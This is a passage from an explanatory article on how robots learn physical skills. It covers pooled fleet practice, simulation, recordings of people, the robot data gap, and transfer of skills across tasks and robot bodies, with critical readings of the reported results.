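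Wang and colleagues also gave two other methods comparable practice. One imitated human corrections and successful attempts from about 60 robot-hours. The other, an existing reinforcement learning method, used two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. Both scored 0.85. This is decent evidence that how a learner uses a fleet's experience matters a good deal, since the second method did no better than the first despite having twice as much new practice. The results show little about the benefit of pooling itself, because the team never ran the experiment with fewer robots or with each task learning only from its own recordings. The scores therefore don't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of 60 more hours of practice.

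### Ninety-six robots

The phone packer comes from the most recent of the three experiments, published in October 2026. Yu and colleagues call their approach Collective Experience Learning. Its main idea is to use the robots' failures to choose which of their successes the policy should imitate.

Suppose a robot sets the lid on the box, the lid falls off, and the operator marks the attempt as a failure. The software takes a clip of up to three seconds from the recording. The clip ends a third of a second before the attempt stopped, because the last frames are likely to show only the aftermath.

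The software turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the robot's joint positions. It searches all recent successful attempts across the fleet for stretches with similar frames in the same order. A match can last up to twice as long as the failed stretch. The software keeps the ten best matches, normally adds a second of recording to each end, and has the learner train on them more often. The learner never uses movements from the failed attempt as examples.

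Each short piece of a successful recording has a priority, which sets how often it turns up in training:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

The overlap is 1 if the piece lies inside one of the matches, 0 if it lies outside all of them, and in between if it straddles an edge. A new piece starts with a priority of 0.5. If a piece keeps matching failures, its priority climbs towards 1 / (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, so it turns up about 17 times as often as a new one. If the fleet stops making that mistake, the priority halves after five or six more searches. So if lids keep toppling, the learner spends more time on recordings of lids going on properly, and less once the toppling stops.

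This selection made a large difference. With 16 robots, the full method packed 86.7% of the boxes. When the team switched off the search and let the policy imitate successes at random, it packed 64.2%, which was worse than the 79.2% it had started with. Leaving out the extra second at each end lowered the rate to 57.5%. These results suggest that pooling successful recordings is not enough by itself.

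The team also varied the size of the fleet while giving every robot the same practice time. They then tested each policy on 120 boxes using the two test robots.

| Training robots | Boxes packed (of 120) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 95 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 61 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 85 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 104 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 111 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 114 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 118 | 98.3% |

Small fleets made the policy worse. With four robots, its success rate fell by more than a third, and with eight it was still below the starting point. Success rates also fell when eight robots practised assembling the stool (from 81.7% to 75.0%) and when two practised plugging in a phone charger (from 60.0% to 40.0%). According to Yu and colleagues, this is probably because a small fleet's successes are too similar to address every kind of failure. The number of robots needed seems to depend on the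 task, since four were enough to reach 90.0% with the charger.

With 16 or more robots, the policy beat its starting point, and the number of failed boxes fell from 16 to 2. That drop is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between six failures with 64 robots and two with 96 could well be.

Across the whole table, doubling the number of robots roughly halves the failures. But every robot practised for the same time, so 96 robots also had six times as much total practice as 16. The experiment doesn't show whether 16 robots would have reached 98.3% if they had practised six times as long. They might have, or they might have levelled off below that if the variety that comes from many slightly different robots and workstations matters as much as the total amount of practice. Separating the two effects would require comparing fleets of different sizes with the same total robot-hours,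 which the experiment didn't do.

More frequent updates weren't always better either. With 16 robots, the policy succeeded with 75.0% of boxes when the fleet got new weights every 100 training steps, 86.7% at every 500 steps and 80.0% at every 1,500. The team says very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version of the policy, while infrequent ones leave the robots practising with an outdated version. The difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be chance, but the one between 100 and 500 probably isn't. This pattern can't be a general rule, though, because the other two AgiBot systems sent out new weights every 25 and 50 steps and still improved. The best interval presumably depends on the learning method and on how quickly the recordings arrive.

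The chosen settings also performed best in each of these side tests. If the team picked them because they did well on the same two test robots, the 86.7% is a little too high. Some fairly small changes to the settings made the results worse than the starting policy's, so another laboratory that tried the same idea with slightly different settings might conclude that it doesn't work.

### Keeping a fleet running

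Faults interrupt a large fleet far more often than a single robot. During the 96-robot run, 22 robots had a total of 30 faults, or one every 22 minutes on average, including network failures, flat batteries and joint problems. The system restarted each affected robot while the others kept working, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time to faults.

Stopping the whole fleet at every fault would have been simpler, but it would have lost much more practice. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's records and found that if every fault had stopped all the robots for ten minutes, they would have completed 74% as many attempts. In the team's model, a fleet of 1,024 robots with the same fault rate would have only about 17% of its time left for practice under that rule, because a restart would be in progress most of the time.

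Waiting for every robot to finish an attempt before each policy update would have been even worse. Each round would have lasted as long as its slowest robot, and the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts. Combining what physical robots have learned takes a good deal of engineering, although Hinton treats this step as the easy part. These results suggest that the engineering works, at least for one day at one site.

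### The people around the robots

The 96 phone-packing robots no longer needed anyone to steer them, but they still needed people to mark attempts, reset the tables and watch for danger, so they all stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch.

According to the records, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment outside the lunch break. Only about one of the other 31 was stopped by a fault, so most of the rest were presumably waiting for someone to mark the attempt and reset the table. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. If marking and resetting took a person one minute per attempt, which is a guess, the job would need about 24 people working without a pause. The work grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so a bigger fleet needs more people unless someone automates the marking and resets.

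Corrections are harder to scale, because the operator has to notice the problem in time and know how to fix it. In the previous stage, when operators took over from struggling robots, adding more robots soon stopped helping. Stool assembly reached 80.0% with corrections from four robots, stayed there with eight and fell to 63.3% with 16. Phone packing rose only from 65.0% with eight robots to 67.5% with 16. The team thinks the operators may not have been able to keep up, though it also mentions changes in the data as a possible cause.

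The number of robots one operator can supervise depends heavily on the quality of the policy. In the recordings of corrected phone packing, a person was in control 58% of the time. At that rate, one operator can't properly look after even two robots. Once the policy had reached 79.2%, the team recorded another 458 attempts to train a rival method, and a person was in control for only 4.5% of the time. One operator could then in theory serve 22 robots, but only if no two needed help at once. If each robot needs help independently of the rest, two or more of the 22 will need it at the same moment about a quarter of the time. With ten robots, that falls to about 7%.

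*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to allocate human help when more robots need it than there are people free. A rule ranks the robots by how much each one needs a person, based for instance on how unsure its policy is or how likely it is to fail, and the available people go to the robots at the top. The team judges each rule by how much the fleet achieves for the human effort it uses. Most of the tests were in simulation, where operators don't get tired or need time to work out what a robot was trying to do. A real operator switching between ten robots would probably do worse.

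### Grippers and hands

Yu and colleagues also compared their policies with six human operators, who each steered the robots through 20 attempts at every task under the same rules for success. The operators packed 75.0% of the phones, while the policy trained on 96 robots packed 98.3%. The policies beat the operators' average on all five tasks, by 16.7 percentage points overall.

This is a real achievement because the policy and the operators used the same body. It also shows that a policy that starts by imitating human operators can become more reliable than the average operator, so practice and selection must have added something that the demonstrations lacked.

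But the operators varied widely. On phone packing, the weakest packed 5 boxes out of 20 and the two best packed 19 each. With so few attempts, the best operators' results can't be distinguished from the policy's 98.3% success rate. On stool assembly, two operators succeeded 20 times out of 20, against 93.3% for the policy. The average operator is a fairly easy standard to beat, and the policy hasn't clearly outperformed the best ones.

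The experiment had no group that packed the boxes by hand, so it does not show that the robots pack phones better than people do. Steering a robot is an awkward skill of its own. The operator works through a pair of simple grippers, generally with little or no sense of touch, and under these rules an attempt failed after three empty grasps in a row or more than eight seconds without progress. Factory workers using their own hands would hardly notice most of the difficulties that caused the operators to fail. They would probably have made very few mistakes, and they would almost certainly have needed less than the two or three minutes that the robot takes for each box.

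## Practice in simulation and learning from recordings of people

To practise more in a day, the phone-packing fleet needed more robots and more people to reset the tables. Simulation removes both limits. A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. One computer can run thousands of simulated robots side by side and put them back on their feet instantly when they fall. Their practice adds up like this:

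simulated experience = parallel copies × simulator speed × clock time

At a simulator speed of 1, one second passes in the simulation for every real second. At that speed, 4,096 copies running for 20 minutes produce 81,920 minutes of experience, or about 57 days.

### Learning to walk in 20 minutes

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to train it to cross rough ground and climb stairs. Training took just under 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Other researchers had needed 12 to 120 hours to train comparable policies.

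The training repeats a short cycle:

1. Fifty times a second, the policy receives each robot's speed, tilt, joint positions and joint velocities, its own previous command, and the height of the ground at 108 points around the robot.
2. The policy outputs a target position for each joint, and the simulator works out what happens next.
3. The software calculates a reward from nine terms. Following the commanded speed and direction earns reward, while jerky movements, high motor forces and knocking a knee against a step reduce it.
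4. After 24 of these steps, about half a second of walking, the training algorithm uses all 98,304 records (4,096 × 24) to make movements that turned out better than expected more likely. Every copy then continues with the new weights.

The team ran this cycle 1,500 times, which comes to 12 minutes of walking per copy and about 819 hours in total, not 1,365. Counting the time spent updating the weights, each simulated robot apparently ran slower than a real one, so all the time saved came from running 4,096 of them at once.

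The robots also moved through levels of increasing difficulty, as in a video game. Stair steps rose from 5 to 20 centimetres high, and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. A robot that walked off the edge of its eight-metre square started on harder ground next time, while one that covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required went back a level.

A policy trained in only one simulated world may learn that world's quirks. If the ground always has the same friction, the policy can learn a stride that slips on smoother ground. Engineers therefore vary the physics at random. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the robots every ten seconds. Many other projects also vary the robot's mass, in case it carries a load or weighs more than its specification, and the delay between command and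 movement, because real motors and electronics take time to respond. Rudin's team varied neither, but used a neural network to reproduce how ANYmal's motors turn commands into force.

With this kind of training, the policy learns a way of walking that works across the whole range of simulated friction. Nobody has to measure the real floor's friction, as long as it falls within that range.

The real ANYmal climbed and descended stairs and got over obstacles with no further training. It was less robust than in simulation, mainly because its laser-scanned map of the ground had errors, so the team limited it to 0.6 metres a second, a slow walk. They published videos of the real robot but no success rate. The 20 minutes also don't include a good deal of work by the researchers, who had to adjust the reward to get a policy they could use on the real robot, because policies often dragged a leg or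 held the body at an odd height.

Simulation also made it practical for Rudin and colleagues to run a comparison that the 96-robot experiment lacked. They trained groups of between 128 and 16,384 simulated robots on the same total amount of experience. Small groups produced slightly worse policies, probably because one robot's successive moments are so similar. Results dropped sharply in very large groups because each robot supplied too short a stretch of walking to learn from. Spreading the same amount of practice over more robots therefore seems to help up to a point. But the simulated robots were identical, so the comparison can't show how much a real fleet gains from differences in hardware and workstations.

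### 140 years of football

In September 2026 the American company Skild AI announced that its robot model, S1, had learned to play football in 140 years of simulated play. That is about 1.2 million hours, or 1,500 times as much practice as ANYmal had. Simulating this would take twelve and a half days with 4,096 copies running at real-time speed. The companies involved haven't published the actual training time, the number of parallel matches or the computing power, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026).

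Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a training stage in which a policy's only objective was to score goals. The policy played against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Over time it began to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle, and get up after a fall, although none of these had a separate reward. Skild then put the policy on a real humanoid robot.

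The single objective applies only to this last stage, and S1 had a lot of human guidance in addition to the 140 years. Humanoids Daily reports that S1 had earlier gone through drills in kicking and in dribbling at different speeds and directions, each with its own reward and a human movement as a reference. Before the drills, Skild had pretrained S1 on videos of people, recordings from sensor gloves, simulation and teleoperation.

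Skild argues that models pretrained on human data can't exceed human ability, and that self-play can take them further. Its main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that beat an earlier champion program at the board game Go by 100 games to 0 after three days of playing itself. But a computer can represent the rules of Go perfectly, while a football simulator only approximates the ball, the floor and the robot's ankles. Over 140 years of simulated practice, a policy has plenty of time to learn to exploit those approximations. Skild has published no match results or success rates, and says in its own post that robot football in general is still far below human level.

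*RoboNaldo* used a similar sequence, starting from a recording of one human kick and then using rewards to improve on it. A real humanoid shooting from three metres missed its target by an average of 0.73 metres with a still ball and 0.86 metres with a moving one. The first error is about 14 degrees, which is poor aim. The shots were fairly fast, though, at up to 13.1 metres a second, or 59% to 71% of the speed reported for professionals in open play.

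### Why hands are harder than legs

Simulation works better for walking than for handling objects. To simulate walking, a simulator has to get only a few contacts right, between firm feet and the ground, and a robot that puts a foot down slightly wrong can correct itself with the next step. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a grip depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations of the material, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. These are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

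Cloth and cables are even harder to simulate because they change shape. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a towel can crumple in countless ways, so a simulator has to track many points on it and how each pulls on its neighbours. Their properties are also harder to vary at random. An engineer can vary friction by picking a number between 0.5 and 1.25, but no single number describes how a charging cable springs back after months in a coil.

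Trial and error also needs some early success to build on. A robot dog gets a small reward for lurching forward a little, but a robot swinging a hammer gets nothing until it hits the nail. If a task takes ten movements in a row and a beginner gets each one right one time in ten, it will succeed once in ten billion attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, 4,096 copies running at real-time speed would take about nine months to get their first success.

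The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot failed to learn hammering from a success-or-failure reward alone. With points for partial progress, such as touching the hammer, it learned in 50 hours, but it used an awkward grip that probably wouldn't have worked with real friction. Developers also have to do a lot of work to set up such points for each new task. With 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned in about six hours and its technique was better.

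Newer simulation projects try to close the gap between simulation and reality by using a wide variety of environments. Understanding AI reports that the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, generated 5,704 hours of simulated object handling in 94,200 different environments. A real robot could then do several simple jobs, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers used only rigid objects and ones with hinges or similar joints. They describe handling cloth, rope and food, and fitting one part into another, as an open challenge. The phone packer's cable and charger would fall into that category.

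A learned video model is a neural network trained on huge numbers of videos until it can predict the frames that come next. Google's pushing robots used a simpler model of this kind in 2016. In principle, the network can learn how a towel folds from videos of towels, without anyone writing equations for the physics. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes policies built on such a network. These policies output a series of movements together with a video of what the robot's cameras should see if the robot carries them out.

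NVIDIA, which makes the model, reports one controlled comparison between two policies with the same final training. The policy that started from a version of the network also trained on movement data from many sources succeeded on 36.8% of the RoboLab benchmark, compared with 28.1% for the other. NVIDIA credits the architecture, but the comparison as described varies the earlier training, so the additional movement data seems a likelier cause. Video models can also predict a cable that looks right on screen but has the wrong stiffness.

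### Recording people

Simulation can't yet provide good practice for most manual work, so developers also need recordings of real tasks. They collect these in several ways, and the cheaper methods generally provide less information about how a robot should move its own body.

Teleoperation gives recordings that most closely match what the robot can do. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the robot can make every recorded movement because it has already made it. But each hour of recording requires a robot and a person to steer it, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

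People can also record demonstrations without a robot, using a camera-equipped hand-held gripper like the robot's. The recording then shows roughly what the robot's wrist camera would see. Gloves and exoskeletons that make the wearer move more like a robot serve the same purpose.

The cheapest equipment for recording people is a head-mounted camera. In May 2026, according to Understanding AI, a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their baseball caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms. Preparing footage for training may cost more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put filming at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700 yuan.

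There still isn't much robot data. In September 2026 the largest open robot dataset was ABC-130K, which *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduced in June. It has 3,553 hours of two-armed robots doing 195 tasks, about as many hours as a person is awake in eight months. Pooling datasets helps a bit. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes combining nine open datasets, some of them simulated, to get just over 11,000 hours. Companies also hold private recordings, and more people are sharing their recordings. Robotics became the second most popular type of dataset in 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, according to UA.News' *Robotics data ranks second on Hugging Face*.

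### The 100,000-year gap

In a 2025 article, Goldberg estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to have as much data as chatbots.

The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, it would take five. Goldberg presumably doesn't expect collection to stay at a constant rate, since most of his article is about how to speed it up.

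It also counts only recordings that combine video with a robot's motor commands. The gap is already smaller if recordings of people count too. *Ep#102* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Lightwheel, a data company, released 100,000 hours of first-person video in 2026. In November NVIDIA released another 100,000 hours, with head and hand tracking, from an internal collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). But a million hours is only 114 years, which leaves the total short by a factor of nearly 900.

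The weakest premise is that robots need as much data as chatbots. The 100,000 years are what developers happened to use for language and images, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for physical skills. Robots may need less, because their models can start from what vision-language models have already learned, or more, if fine handling depends on details that most recordings miss. A single job clearly requires far less, as the phone packer shows, so the argument from the data gap applies only to general-purpose robots. Goldberg accepts that more data will eventually produce them and disputes only how soon.

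### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and now runs a warehouse robot company, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticized companies such as Tesla and Figure that planned to train humanoids on video of people working. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record, store and replay them. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, which human dexterity depends on. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

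Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

The videos show how much a person who has always relied on touch loses without it. The woman still lit the match in the end, and her difficulty doesn't show that a machine designed without touch can't learn the task. The phone packer's policy learned to stand a charger in a slot and close a lid, although it had no touch sensors. Brooks endorses a colleague's estimate that learning from demonstrations gives a precision of about one to three centimetres, and the packing task probably needs finer precision than that. But the phone packer practised on real robots, so its training reflected real friction and forces in a way that video of people can't, even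 though nothing measured them directly.

Proponents of learning from video usually argue that a robot can learn most of a task this way and the rest from a small amount of its own experience. According to El Español's *Robots que aprenden a hacer tareas viendo vídeos de humanos* (2026), Skild concedes that video shows neither forces nor touch, but says that less than an hour of robot data is enough to make up for this. In August 2026 the company presented S1 as able to carry out an unfamiliar task after a single video, with no change to its weights. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* points out that the headline score of 66% comes from an unreleased internal benchmark, with no trial counts and no outside system for comparison.

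Another project, EgoScale, reported gains from pretraining on video of people, but EconoTimes notes that it also used matching demonstrations by people and robots, plus further training on robots. All this suggests that video helps prepare a robot, which is compatible with Brooks's view that video alone won't produce dexterity. The newest large collections don't settle whether he is right, because NVIDIA's recordings track hand movements but not touch or joint forces, as O'Shei notes.

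Some researchers are trying to record the sense of touch, which visual data misses. Brooks praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some of the force on the robot's joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. He calls it a step beyond visual data, though still a long way from capturing everything a human hand senses.

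### Waiting for robots to collect their own data

Robots that do useful work could supply data without anyone paying for it separately. As the policy improved, more customers would buy robots, and those robots would record more data.

With enough robots, this would close Goldberg's gap quickly. A thousand robots would take less than four hours to record as many hours of data as ABC-130K contains, and a million working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in about five weeks.

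Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Understanding AI that getting the first million is a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots have to do useful work before customers will deploy them, but they probably need a lot of data before they can do useful work.

Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering for whatever the learned parts can't yet do reliably. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, sells parcel-sorting machines that work this way. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps them. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data, more than 50 times as many hours as ABC-130K. The company has used this data to help with a related job, stacking parcels. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this strategy, but Ambi shows that robots can collect useful training data while doing paid work.

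It's less clear how much a robot can learn from a narrow job. Factories already have thousands of robots working around the clock, but as Goldberg says, their owners save little of the data, partly because a robot that repeats the same weld all day records almost nothing new. Parcels vary more than welds, but 22 years of sorting them won't teach a robot much about opening fridges or folding sheets. Robots in homes would record far more varied data, but few people will buy one until it can cope with a kitchen it has never seen, and developers are short of the varied data needed to train it for that.

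## Transferring skills to new tasks and different robots

Transfer is the gain on one task, place or robot from training on another. If 22 years of parcel sorting helped a robot open a fridge, that would be transfer. People transfer skills well. Someone who has packed phones for a month will probably pack tablets well on the first morning, even at a different table. If robots could do the same, each new job would need only a little new data, and the shortage of robot data would matter much less.

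### Measuring the gain

At least four things can change between the training and the job:

- the object, such as a larger phone in a different box
- the place, such as a room with dimmer lighting and a higher table
- the task, such as wrapping a gift instead of packing a phone
- the embodiment, such as a five-fingered hand instead of a gripper

A robot can cope with one of these changes but not another. The phone packer worked on two robots that had supplied no data, but they were the same model as the others and packed the same phones.

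The gain is the difference between two success rates:

gain = success with the other data − success without it

Suppose a robot succeeds at a new task 60% of the time after 20 demonstrations, and 75% of the time if its developers first pretrain the policy on recordings from other robots. The gain from transfer is 15 percentage points. Without the 60% figure, the developers couldn't tell whether transfer had helped, because the task might be easy enough for the robot to reach 75% from the 20 demonstrations alone.

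Comparing two policies isolates the effect of one difference only if everything else about them is the same, which is often not the case. For example, NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1.5, its 2025 robot model, succeeded with unfamiliar objects 15% of the time, and 55% after further training that included videos of people handling those objects. The videos may account for most of the 40-point gain, but other parts of the further training could have contributed.

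Training on recordings from other tasks or robots can make a robot perform worse. If most of those recordings show robots reaching for objects from above, the robot may try to do the same with a box on a shelf, even when there is no room above the box.

Open X-Embodiment, a project that Google DeepMind led in 2023, found that training on data from many robots can improve or worsen a model's performance. Researchers from 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 different robots, and the team retrained two of Google's existing models on a mixture of them. In laboratories with little data of their own, the smaller model succeeded about 50% more often than the method each laboratory had been using. But on Google's own robot, which already had a large dataset, the same model's success rate fell from 92% when it learned only from that robot's recordings to 73% with the mixture.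 A far larger model reached 91% with the mixture, which suggests that the smaller one didn't have enough weights to learn from so many robots at once.

The team also tested the larger model on skills that appeared in recordings of another arm, the WidowX, but not in the Google robot's own. The Google robot succeeded about 76% of the time, compared with about 43% when the team left the WidowX data out of training. This is fairly clean evidence that the WidowX data helped the Google robot. However, most of the robots in the project had a single arm with a two-fingered gripper, so the team could describe nearly every movement with the same seven numbers, which gave the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it was open.

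### A thousand tasks in a day

A robot can also learn many tasks quickly with very little pretraining if the method builds in some knowledge of how tasks work. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues at Imperial College London taught one robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks in less than 24 hours of demonstration time, or under 90 seconds per task.

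One method divides each task into two phases. In the alignment phase, the robot brings its gripper to the right position relative to the object. In the interaction phase, it manipulates the object, for example by pulling a plug or tipping a jug. The robot keeps a library with one demonstration per task. When it gets an instruction, it searches the library for the demonstration that best matches the wording and the object's shape. It then works out how the object's position differs from that in the recording, moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point and replays the recorded movement.

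In 2,200 tests, the robot succeeded about 78% of the time on the tasks in its library and about 68% of the time with new objects of a similar kind. The same action with a different object counted as a separate task, so the robot learned far fewer than a thousand kinds of movement. The tasks were also short. If a job combined ten of them, each with an independent 78% chance of success, the robot would complete it about one time in twelve. The robot also can't adjust if the object slips during the replay.

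The result is still impressive for how little human effort each skill required. The team reports that, with fewer than ten demonstrations per task, dividing the task in two made learning about ten times as data-efficient as training a single policy for the whole movement. But all of the tasks used the same arm and gripper.

### Why a gripper's skill does not run on a hand

The phone packer's policy outputs 16 numbers for each moment, 14 for the arm joints and two for the grippers. Some robot hands have 22 separately controlled joints, so a robot with the same arms and two of these hands needs 14 + 44 = 58 numbers. If someone copied the phone packer's weights to this robot, the network would have no outputs for most of the fingers. Adding 42 empty outputs wouldn't help, because a number that used to close a gripper might now bend a single finger joint.

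A program could translate "close the gripper" into "close all the fingers", but the rest of the movement would often be wrong. A gripper holds a charger between two flat pads, so the policy has learned to turn the gripper until the pads line up with the charger's flat sides. A robotic hand would probably do better to pinch the charger between thumb and forefinger from another angle. The hand also touches the charger in more places, blocks more of the camera's view and looks different from the gripper in every image. According to NVIDIA, a vision-language-action policy trained with a two-finger gripper learns to grasp only with that kind of gripper.

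Transfer in the other direction has similar problems. A hand can roll a small screw between finger and thumb until it points the right way, but a simple gripper has no equivalent movement and would have to put the screw down and pick it up again.

### One model, many bodies

One solution is to divide the network into a large part that all robots share and small parts for each body. As a formula, the command for body b is

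command = D_b(F(E_b(joint readings), images, instruction))

For each robot body b, an encoder E_b converts joint readings into a standard list of numbers, a shared network F uses them to compute an action, and a decoder D_b converts F's output into motor commands for that body. A robot with a new hand needs only a new E_b and D_b, which are small enough to train with much less data, while F keeps what it has learned from every other robot.

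Describing arm movements in a common form also helps. "Move the wrist two centimetres forward" means the same thing for a long arm and a short one, whereas the effect of "turn the third joint by ten degrees" depends on the arm. Finger movements still have to be translated separately.

EgoScale, NVIDIA's project on pretraining from video of people, used a model with such body-specific parts. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the data consisted of 20,854 hours of first-person video, about 50 hours of people wearing gloves and wrist cameras arranged as on the robot, and about four hours from the robot itself. The robot's task completion rate rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

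Between those two numbers, the completion rate rose by roughly 0.09 for each doubling of the video. That pace can't last long, because another twentyfold increase would bring the rate to 1.12, above the maximum of 1. The robot's hand also had 22 joints and moved much like a human one. The gains were still large when the team transferred the skills to a three-fingered hand, but according to the survey, it is an open question whether the approach works equally well for hands very unlike ours.

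### Working out each arm's limits

Geometry can do part of this work without any training data. Take an arm that moves in a plane, with an upper arm and a forearm that are each 40 centimetres long. If the elbow is bent by an angle θ, with 0° meaning straight, the distance from shoulder to hand is

r = 80 cm × cos(θ/2)

The hand can't reach beyond 80 centimetres. Moving it outwards also gets harder near that limit, because turning the elbow hardly changes how far the hand reaches. To move the hand outwards at 10 centimetres a second, the elbow has to turn at about 20 degrees a second when it is bent by 90 degrees, but at about 330 degrees a second when it is only 5 degrees from straight. Engineers call the fully stretched position a singularity. A path that is easy for one robot may take a robot with shorter arms past its reach or too close to a singularity.

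Software can calculate all of this from the lengths of the arm's parts and the range of each joint. In 2026, researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, used this kind of geometry to transfer one human demonstration to three different robot arms without machine learning. Nobody had to collect data for each arm, and an engineer can check the calculation more easily than a network's weights. But geometry covers only where an arm can go and how fast, not how a charging cable will spring back or how hard to press on a lid.

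### Predicting the result along with the movement

World action models are policies that predict future video together with movements. A lid placed on a box ends up in the same place whether a person, a gripper or a robot hand put it there, so a network that predicts this can learn it from videos of any of them. The robot's own data then mainly has to teach the network which motor commands produce the movements in the video. NVIDIA argues that vision-language-action models lack this knowledge because they start from networks trained to describe images in words, which don't learn things like where an object lands when a gripper lets go.

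DreamZero, which NVIDIA published in 2026, is an early example of skill transfer between robots. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* reports that the model adapted to a new robot with as little as 30 minutes of "play data" (varied movements without a set task) and could still attempt tasks it had learned on other robots. Its performance on tasks it had never practised also improved with 10 to 20 minutes of first-person video of people, although the video contained no motor commands.

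If these results hold up, half an hour of recordings could be enough to adapt a fleet of identical robots, though individual sites might still need adjustments.

The approach has drawbacks. Predicting video takes a lot of computing, and early versions needed several seconds for each prediction, though NVIDIA has since sped DreamZero up to seven predictions a second. Models that learn from ordinary flat video can also judge depth poorly, so the robot reaches too far or not far enough even when the predicted video looks right. NVIDIA says that moving to a different robot still requires fine-tuning, and that transfer between very different bodies is an open challenge.

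### Sharing programs instead of weights

Skills can also pass between robots as text. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large language model writes ordinary programs for robots, using ready-made functions for finding objects, planning paths and gripping. While a program runs, the software records the inputs, result and camera images for every function call. If the robot fails, the language model reads this record, looks for the cause, changes the program and tries again.

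In one simulated task, a robot found a radio on a table but never reached it. The record showed that the program kept choosing a destination within about 20 centimetres of the table edge, where the collision-avoidance software wouldn't let the robot go. The language model rewrote the program to try several directions of approach. It then saved the fix as a short note describing the symptoms of the problem, when to use the fix and how to apply it. A second copy of the model had to make the fix work before the note could go into the shared library.

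This kind of note doesn't depend on how many joints a robot has. The team took three of these notes, written by the system while working with a simulated Franka arm, and tested them on a real two-armed robot with different control software. A language model wrote programs for the real robot with and without the relevant note. The table shows how often the finished programs worked and how many millions of tokens (short pieces of words) the model processed while writing them.

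| Task | Success without note | Success with note | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Lift a drinks can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 | 81.7 |

The gains in success are 0, 30 and 55 points. They are less certain than 20 trials would suggest, because all 20 trials in each cell test the same program, and the language model might by luck have written a better or worse one on another run. The team also chose which three notes to test. Still, every task used fewer tokens, which is a good sign, and the can task used almost ten times fewer.

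In simulation, Lu and colleagues built a library from 90 short tasks and tested it on longer tasks that the system had never seen. The system had no chance to correct its programs, which succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier program-writing system. The two systems differ in other ways, so the library doesn't explain the whole difference, but success rose steadily as the team enlarged the library from nothing to 25, 50 and 90 tasks. The system checks each note in the library only once, and Lu and colleagues warn that outdated or misleading notes can hurt performance on individual tasks.

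Robots that use programs also benefit when the language model improves. On one group of simulated tasks, success rose from 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5, without any extra robot data. But the programs can use only the functions that engineers have provided, and the process is slow and expensive. When GPT-6 Astra used a real robot to work on a Rubik's Cube, it failed in its first, 51-minute session but solved the cube in the next two. By the third session, notes from the earlier ones had helped cut the time per turn from 17 minutes to about three. That session's 25 turns cost an estimated $2.89 each, or about $72 in total.

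### GR00T 2

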